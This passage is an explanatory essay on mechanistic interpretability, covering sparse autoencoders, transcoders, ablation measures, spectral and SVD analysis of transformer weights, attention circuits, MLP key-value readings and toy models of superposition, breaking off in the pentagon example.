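# Whether the weights of neural networks contain interpretable structure that sparse features leave out

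## Weights, activations and sparse features

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs, in terms of parts that a person can understand. A network's weights are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes, which change with each input. Since 2023, much of the research on language models has studied activations, mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features". Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as being in Arabic script.

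A list of features may leave out two kinds of structure. The first is how the features are arranged relative to one another. Each feature is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and some sets of directions form ordered patterns. For example, the directions for the days of the week lie on a circle in order. SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Researchers disagree about whether this hypothesis can account for the circle. The second kind is structure in the weights. Features describe a network's activations at a given moment, while the weights determine how the network computes them. The weights may divide into parts that are meaningful on their own, or they may be only a low-level record of the computation that can be understood only through the activations.

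### Inside a transformer

A weight matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. Entry $i$ of the output is the sum $\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, so $W_{ij}$ sets how strongly input entry $j$ contributes to output entry $i$. The model's parameters are its weight matrices and some added constants called biases.

Present language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then adds to that vector step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. With $x$ for the residual stream at one token position, a standard block makes two updates:

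$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

The attention layer has several heads $h$ that work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. Its first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its size. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each of the resulting numbers, called neurons. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix returns the result to the size of the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The probabilities for the next token are computed from these logits.

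Both kinds of layer use one matrix to take input from the residual stream and another to add their output to it. Multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one therefore gives the direct effect of the earlier layer on the later, even with many layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They also point out that the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every connected matrix to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It therefore makes more sense to look for meaning in directions than in individual coordinates.

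The usual measure of how close two directions are is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ it is about 0.71.

Unlike residual-stream coordinates, neurons each pass through the nonlinear function separately, which made them the obvious candidates for units of meaning. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

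### A weight matrix as readers and writers

The simplest useful weight matrix measures how far its input points along one direction and outputs a second direction, scaled by the result. Take a reading direction $v = (1,2)$ and a writing direction $u = (3,1)$:

$$W = uv^\top = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 6\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(2,1)$ the reader gives $1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 = 4$, so the output is $4u = (12,4)$, the same result as multiplying the input by $W$ directly. For $(2,-1)$ the reader gives 0, so the output is zero. Every output is a multiple of $u$, so $W$ has rank one.

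Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, but in endlessly many ways. Here are two for the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand split copies the two coordinates separately, and the right-hand split copies the two diagonals separately. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either split, but the inputs might. If every input that occurs points along one diagonal or the other, the diagonal split needs only one component for each input, while the coordinate split needs both. Parameter decomposition relies on this kind of reasoning. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search a model's weight matrices for rank-one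 pieces, chosen so that any single input needs only a few of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE looks for the same economy in activations. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have a dictionary of $m$ features, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$. In the notation of *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), lightly adapted, the encoder, the decoder and the loss that training minimises are

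$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1$$

The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which makes every entry of the sparse code $f(x)$ zero or positive. Entry $i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the entries of the code, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Without a sparsity requirement, the problem would have no unique solution, because infinitely many codes can rebuild the same $x$ when there are more features than dimensions. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a hard limit and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) used $k = 32$ in *Evaluating SAE interpretability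 without explanations*.

The decoder matrix has $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Column $i$ is the decoder vector $d_i$, the direction that feature $i$ adds when it is active, so the rebuilt activation is $b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. Row $i$ of the encoder is the feature's reader, the direction it reads from the activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so each feature reads and writes along the same vector. Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices and gave every decoder vector length 1. Without this constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the code entries and stretching the decoder vectors to compensate, which would not make the code any sparser.

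Their main dictionary has 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons, and they trained it on 8 billion activation vectors. Its decoder holds about 2.1 million numbers, none of which appear in a list of short feature descriptions such as "Arabic script" and "DNA sequences". *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that nobody should accept a decoder matrix as an explanation more readily than a list of weight matrices, because the weights would also reproduce the activations and are just as opaque. On this view, the feature geometry, meaning how the decoder's columns are placed, still needs explaining.

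The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the features depend on it. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one that fires on base64, a scheme for encoding data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that decode to readable text. With 16,384 they found many more. When several narrower features replace a broad one like this, it is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has an idealised set of fine-grained features, packed closely together, which a small dictionary can only summarise. But splitting could also be an artefact of the sparsity penalty, which is lower when one feature represents a frequent combination than when two features represent it jointly. The base64 example alone does not show which explanation is correct.

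### Transcoders

An SAE rebuilds the vector that it receives. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the encoder and decoder equations above with ReLU and change only the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1,$$

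where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z(x)$ its sparse code. An SAE describes a state of the network. A transcoder stands in for one of its computations, with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time.

This makes it possible to trace connections without running any text. Consider feature $i$ in an early transcoder and feature $j$ in a later one. At a given token the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

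$$z_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i\cdot e_j\bigr),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder vector of $j$. Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the input; the product in brackets is a fixed number. A similar product gives the direct effect of every vocabulary token on a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", from which Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that it generally fires on Polish surnames. Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as SAE features in their blind comparison, 41 out of 50 against 38 out of 50.

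However, the fixed numbers belong partly to the transcoder, which is a second network with its own learned weights. Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder has a different functional form from the layer it replaces, which makes it hard to relate the transcoder's description of the computation to the original layer's weights and nonlinearities.

### Ablation and the measures of damage

Ablation means removing or shrinking a part of the model to see what changes. To ablate an SAE feature, Bricken and colleagues run the model on the text up to the MLP layer, subtract the feature's contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation, and run the rest of the model. One can similarly ablate a rank-one component of a weight matrix by multiplying it by 0, or partially ablate it by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1.

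Two measures show how much damage results. One is cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ averaged over a body of text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An example from Bricken and colleagues shows how to calculate it and one reason neurons become polysemantic. Suppose four equally common contexts A, B, C and D each call for a different next token, and a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly there (loss 0) and divides its probability evenly among three tokens elsewhere (loss $\ln 3$), for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always chooses between two tokens and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training on cross-entropy favours the neuron that fires in both contexts.

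Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence leaves the real next token out of it and compares the altered model with the original. With $P$ for the original's probabilities and $Q$ for the altered model's,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero only when the two agree. Say the original splits its probability evenly between two tokens and an ablation shifts this to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.51. If the favoured token happens to come next, cross-entropy on it *falls* from 0.69 to 0.11. An ablation can thus look harmless, or even helpful, by one measure while changing what the model does.

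### The intruder test

Whether the inputs that activate a feature belong together is a matter of judgement, which the intruder test turns into a score. The test derives from a 2009 test of topic models in which people picked the odd word out of a list. In Paulo and Belrose's version, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only some other feature. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The active tokens in the four passages are highlighted, as are a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The four passages all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test scores weak and strong activations separately.

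Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. Average accuracy was 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, ranked the features much as the humans did (a rank correlation of 0.85), but the small model Llama 3.1 8B was only 27% accurate, so a low score may be due to the judge as much as to the feature.

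There is also no agreed threshold for calling a feature interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, counts a feature as interpretable if its accuracy is at least 50%. Only 61 of the 141 features scored in the paper meet even the laxer criterion of doing significantly better than chance.

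### Three senses of "interpretable"

Researchers call a feature or a weight component interpretable for three reasons, which roughly match three criteria that Bricken and colleagues set for a good decomposition.

The most modest property is *describable inputs*, meaning that the unit fires on inputs that a person can characterise. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of Bricken and colleagues' model but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active, and 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The intruder test measures only this property. Having describable inputs is weaker evidence about the model than it looks, because the pattern in those inputs may come partly from the text. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the scrambled model, they still got many features that fire on a single token, such as "span" or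 "file", but they could not find sensible descriptions for the rest.

*Predictable effects* is a stronger claim. It means that removing the unit, or forcing it on, changes the output as its description would suggest. Ablating the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and holding it at a high value made the model produce Arabic-script text. SAE training uses only the activations, not what the rest of the model does with them, so effects that match the description are good evidence that the feature plays a role in the model's computation.

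The most demanding sense is a *complete account*, in which the parts together explain the whole computation. A common proxy starts with how much a layer lowers the model's loss compared with deleting the layer's output, then measures the share of that reduction that remains when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP layer's benefit, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. They warn against relying on such figures, since the remainder may hide a long tail of ever rarer features. The figures also use the SAE's exact feature activations, so they don't test the descriptions that people attach to the features. Paulo and Belrose tried running a model on feature activations predicted from such descriptions and report mostly negative results.

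Bushnaq and colleagues set an even stricter standard, requiring a full explanation to be an algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's own. A diagram of which parts influenced which is not enough, because nobody could compute the output from it. They say their own results are still incomplete in this way.

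## Reading raw weight matrices, 2018 to 2022

### Spectra of trained matrices

Training starts from matrices of random numbers. A first way to look for structure in trained weights is therefore to check how far they have moved from randomness. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

The reading directions $v_i$ have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and so do the writing directions $u_i$. The singular value $s_i$, which is never negative, is the strength of piece $i$. The list of these strengths is the matrix's spectrum.

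Random matrix theory predicts the spectrum of pure noise. Take a matrix with $N$ rows and $M$ columns, where $N \ge M$, and fill it with independent Gaussian numbers of mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\lambda$ stand for a squared singular value divided by $N$. As the matrix grows, the density of these values approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, write as

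$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{Q}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda^+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda^-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda^{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2,$$

with $Q = N/M$. Outside the two edges the density is zero. With four times as many rows as columns and a variance of 1, every value should fall between 0.25 and 2.25. A finite matrix can overshoot the upper edge slightly, but for the matrices that Martin and Mahoney examined the overshoot is at most about 0.02. A value of 3 would therefore be very hard to explain as noise.

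In a small three-layer network for classifying images, Martin and Mahoney found a modest departure from the law. Before training, one layer's values ran from 0 to about 3.2. After training, most were still in that range, but several stood apart above the edge, the largest at about 7.2. The spectra of the larger image networks AlexNet and Inception had no clear edge, only a heavy tail in which the density falls off roughly as a power of $\lambda$, so no cut-off separates signal from noise. In a miniature AlexNet, cutting the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update) from 500 to 2 moved the spectra gradually from random-like to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose along the way.

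These departures are good evidence that training leaves structure in the weights, because the same matrices obeyed the law before training. But a spectrum contains only the strengths $s_i$ and none of the directions. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two matrices can both have singular values 2 and 1 even though only one of them swaps the two coordinates. Replacing all the reading and writing directions of a trained layer with random perpendicular ones would wreck the network but leave the spectrum unchanged. Even the heavy tail is ambiguous, because a matrix of independent entries also has a heavy-tailed spectrum if extreme entries are common enough. Martin and Mahoney use such matrices as their model of trained ones.

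Later spectral work examines singular directions as well as singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the weight matrices of the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur prediction for random matrices. Some types of matrix depart strongly from the prediction while others stay close to their random initialization, and this pattern is the same across blocks and in all three models. The departures occur among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, which is surprising because the components with the smallest values are normally the ones to discard. Where the spectrum departs from the prediction, the singular directions also overlap considerably with the main directions in which the layer's activations vary. This overlap links the structure to the data but doesn't show what the high-variance directions represent.

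### Attention heads as two matrix products

Elhage and colleagues obtained descriptions by multiplying matrices together until both ends of the product were tokens. An attention head has four weight matrices. Two of them, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how strongly the token at position $i$ attends to an earlier token at position $j$. Two more, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head copies across. With $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, the attention score and the head's output are

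$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j, \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where the attention weights $A_{ij}$ come from turning the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The four matrices affect the output only through the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK and OV circuits. Reading $W_Q$ alone makes little sense, because one can change it and compensate in $W_K$ without altering any score.

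Elhage and colleagues studied transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers. If such a model has one layer, the head's input is simply the token's starting vector, which comes from the embedding matrix $W_E$. The head's output goes straight to the matrix $W_U$ that produces the logits. Multiplying these in gives two tables with one row and one column per token:

$$\text{QK} = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E, \qquad \text{OV} = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

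An entry in the QK table is the attention score from one token to another, and an entry in the OV table is how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. Together they describe patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier A makes C more likely after B. For example, "Israel" earlier in the text makes "nes" more likely after "K", forming the beginning of "Knesset".

Elhage and colleagues also found many cases in the expanded weights where a head favours wrong phrases along with correct ones. For example, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Attention links "keep" to the current word ("in" or "at") and the OV table links "keep" to the next word ("mind" or "bay"), but no single number links all three.

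Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise an OV table. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own logits, as copying requires. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. Elhage and colleagues treat the measure as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

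In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can use the output of first-layer heads, and the products of weight matrices showed how. A first-layer head passes each token information about the token before it. A second-layer head, called an induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. If "Pot" was followed by "ters" earlier in a text, the head predicts "ters" after the next "Pot". Induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English could not help. A software bug affected the original measurement of how heads combine. The corrected measurement still linked the induction heads to the previous-token head, but showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that looks several tokens back.

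Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They think they understand its algorithm fully, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many for a person to hold in mind. The method also doesn't work on MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP applies a nonlinear function between its two weight matrices, so they can't be multiplied into one. Researchers would have to interpret the neurons individually. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this and suspected that superposition was the reason.

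### MLP weights as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did try to interpret MLP neurons one at a time. Leaving out biases, they write the layer as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

In a transformer's feed-forward layer, neuron $i$ applies the nonlinear function $f$ to the dot product of the layer's input and the key $k_i$, then multiplies the value $v_i$ by the result and adds it to the layer's output. "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next.

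They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and asked graduate students to find patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. This half of the study relied on activations rather than on reading the weights. It also covered only each neuron's strongest activations, and because the students found several patterns per key on average, it is unclear whether each neuron has a single function.

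The values can be read without running any text through the model. Multiplying $v_i$ by the matrix that produces the logits gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, a step known as vocabulary projection. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's top token was the actual next token in the text that most activated its key. The rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then climbed from layer 11 to reach 3.5%. The two tokens therefore match more often than chance would predict, since a random guess would be right 0.0004% of the time, but even at the highest rate more than 96% of neurons fail this strict test. One likely reason is that vocabulary projection assumes every layer uses the same directions as the output. A lower layer may write a direction for a later layer to process, and that direction need not correspond to any set of tokens.

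Single neurons were also poor predictors of the whole layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every value in the layer.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for concepts in place of exact next tokens. Annotators read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, and marked the tokens that shared a theme with at least three others. The comparison with random vectors is important here, because people find themes in random lists too:

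| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons' values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures are the share of top tokens that fitted a concept. For the model's own vectors, they leave out concepts that consisted only of common function words and punctuation. Splitting a layer's output into neurons clearly makes it more readable, though in GPT-2 most tokens still fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think the true share is higher, because annotators saw tokens without context and needed eight and a half minutes per vector. They also found that turning up just 10 values in GPT-2 cut the toxicity of its text by almost half, which a chance resemblance among tokens would not explain. Work on this reading has continued alongside sparse autoencoders. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse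 Autoencoders* (2025) mainly argues what its title states.

### Singular directions in GPT-2

If neurons are the wrong units, directions that combine many neurons might be better. In November 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI company Conjecture, used SVD to find such directions in the OV products and both MLP matrices of three sizes of GPT-2. They then projected the directions that lie in the residual stream onto the vocabulary. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, a direction corresponded to a group of words about fire. Other directions in the model corresponded to words for recordings, politics or places. The same procedure on random matrices produced no such groups.

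Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, the first 40 from the input matrix of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLP layers. They counted a direction as readable if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens shared a meaning. Deeper layers had more readable directions. They separately estimate that about 70% to 80% of the top 50 directions are readable in the later layers, and that most directions in the first few layers are not. They then had GPT-3 propose a meaning for each of the first 30 directions per matrix and check its own proposals. By this method, about 70% to 80% of directions were readable in all three model sizes, but GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists of tokens. Weaker directions were less readable in the hand labels, but not in GPT-3's.

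Millidge and Black tested the effect of individual directions by subtracting single terms $s_i u_i v_i^\top$ from a weight matrix. Removing the fire direction lowered the probability of "fire" after a suitable prompt more than removing other directions from the same head did. Removing a direction associated with ice raised that probability. However, removing one direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because other layers did similar work.

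Readers objected that when two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise will mix their directions, so the SVD cannot reliably identify the right ones within their shared plane. Millidge and Black replied that the singular values in the head they had plotted were reasonably well spaced. Readers also objected that the SVD returns at most as many directions as the matrix has dimensions. If GPT-2 stores 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, most of them cannot appear. A third objection came from information retrieval, where applying the SVD to a table of word counts per document also yields readable themes. The themes may come partly from the text, as with features that have describable inputs. Nobody had measured how much of the model's performance depended on the readable directions.

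Davis Brown, who had worked on the SVD of image networks, also reported mixed results. Singular directions were sometimes more interpretable than neurons, but the strongest direction was systematically less so, and in one network it tended to encode a fur or hair texture common to many classes. In GPT-2, the strongest direction often just separated frequent tokens from rare ones.

A small example shows why a strong singular direction can fail to match anything the network does. Suppose a layer contains two mechanisms. The first reads along $a = (1,0)$ and writes to the first output. The second reads along $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and writes to the second output. The weight matrix is

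$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},$$

which are 1.6 and 0.4, so the singular values are about 1.26 and 0.63. The top reading direction is about $(0.89, 0.45)$. It has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with both $a$ and $b$, because it lies exactly halfway between them, and it writes equally to both outputs. The second direction, about $(0.45, -0.89)$, matches neither mechanism either.

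Ablation would also be misleading. The input $(0.8, -0.6)$ is at right angles to $b$, so it activates only the first mechanism and the output is $(0.8, 0)$. Removing the top singular piece changes the output to $(0.4, -0.4)$. This halves the first mechanism's effect and gives the second output a value that neither mechanism produced.

The SVD fails here because it requires perpendicular reading directions, and those of the two mechanisms are not perpendicular. Even if they were, the two singular values would be equal, so any pair of perpendicular directions would be equally valid. The SVD recovers the mechanisms only if their reading directions are perpendicular, their writing directions are perpendicular, and their strengths differ.

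The same limit applies to newer work. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes splitting MLP matrices into perpendicular rank-one parts, on the grounds that this needs no training and avoids the approximation errors of sparse autoencoders. The SVD reproduces the weights exactly, but it also does so for $W$ in the example above, where it misses both mechanisms. It is also computed from a single matrix, so it ignores what the rest of the network does with the output. Decompositions from late 2024 onward take later layers into account.

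### The case that no short description exists

All this work assumes that the weights contain something compact enough to find. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and practitioners understand those lines. But training then produces millions of weights, and researchers can inspect every one and still not be able to explain how the network tells a cat from a dog.

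Lillicrap and Kording hold that, at least so far, nobody has understood a system without a compact description of it. Three rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but no short set of rules is known for Go, and any short list would leave out many that matter. They expect the problem to be worse for networks with broad, human-like abilities, because most of the knowledge in such a network comes from the world. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that one in a famous song is red, and no principle generates these facts. On this view, people can understand only the network's architecture, objective, learning rule and data.

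They anticipate the reply that physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without listing its atoms. Writing about brains, they answer that atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. But they allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

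Some of the support for this position is too weak to establish it. The large number of possible Go games does not by itself show that good play has no short description, since tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games and good play still needs only three rules. Lillicrap and Kording also report that compression methods could not readily reduce networks for ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, below about 100,000 parameters. That figure reflects the methods of the time, and a better method could lower it.

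There is also direct evidence from grokking that training sometimes finds a short solution. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly begins to handle new ones correctly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall during this change, as if the network had replaced a long list with a rule. But Lillicrap and Kording accept that simple domains allow compact models, so grokking counts against their argument only if something similar happens in networks trained on messy data such as language.

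Elhage and colleagues' small language models suggest that the sceptical view is partly right. The one-layer model fits it well, since its weights can be read entry by entry but amount to billions of separate associations. The induction heads in the two-layer model do not fit it. A sentence or two can describe what they do, the description holds on random tokens, and neither the architecture nor the training objective specifies it. A language model may well combine a limited number of such procedures with a very long store of facts, and a person could still look things up in that store. The disagreement is then about whether understanding requires a compact account of the whole network, or only an account made of parts that are each compact.

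One can predict from the architecture alone that a one-layer model will make mistakes like "keep … at mind", but finding out which mistakes a particular model makes requires its trained weights or extensive testing.

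## The superposition hypothesis and the geometry it predicts, 2022

Superposition would explain why single neurons are so hard to describe. But nobody knows in advance what the true features of a language model are, so nobody can check this explanation directly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They could then see which features a network kept and which directions it used to represent them.

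### The toy model

Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is one feature. The network compresses the list into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then rebuilds the original from it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the compressed space. Writing out a single output shows where the difficulty lies:

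$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Bigr)$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, which is what the other active features add to the reading of feature $i$ because their directions are not at right angles to $W_i$. (Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the counterpart of interference among weights "weight superposition" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.) The formula contains only lengths and dot products, so rotating all the directions together does not change its result. The toy model's geometry is therefore the table of dot products $W^\top W$.

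Two settings describe the data. Sparsity $S$ is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. Otherwise the feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Importance $I_i$ sets how much errors on feature $i$ count in the loss:

$$L = \sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, importance falls by 30% from each feature to the next.

### From few features to many

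Without a ReLU, the network stores the five most important features at right angles and ignores the other fifteen, however sparse the data are. With the ReLU, it does the same on dense data. As the features become sparser, the network stores more features than it has dimensions. The less important features share dimensions first, usually as pairs that point in opposite directions, and at high sparsity all the features share dimensions.

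The smallest case has two equally important features in one dimension and shows why both the ReLU and sparsity matter. Let $W = (1, -1)$ with no bias. If only the first feature is active, the compressed number is $x_1$ and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1) = x_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_1) = 0$, both correct. Without the ReLU, the second output would be $-x_1$. With the ReLU, errors occur only when both features are active, and each output is then too low by the smaller of the two values.

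Let $p = 1 - S$ be the probability that a feature is active. The expected loss of this shared arrangement is $p^2/3$. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always guessing the average of the other has an expected loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing is four times worse when both features are always active (0.333 against 0.083), but about nine times better when each is active a tenth of the time (0.0033 against 0.0308). The two losses are equal at $p = 4/7$.

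Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this case, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The trained networks represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version of the case without the bias. He found that some of the changes between outcomes are gradual, and that there is a further solution for dense, important features, in which both point the same way and the network cannot distinguish them.

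### The pentagon

With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the network goes through three arrangements as the data becomes sparser. On dense data it stores the two most important features at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stores all five as a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, neighbours are 72° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.309. Features that are not neighbours are 144° apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.809. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are

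$$(1,\ 0.309,\ -0.809,\ -0.809,\ 0.309).$$

The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero at no cost. The two neighbours still read 0.309 when they should read zero.

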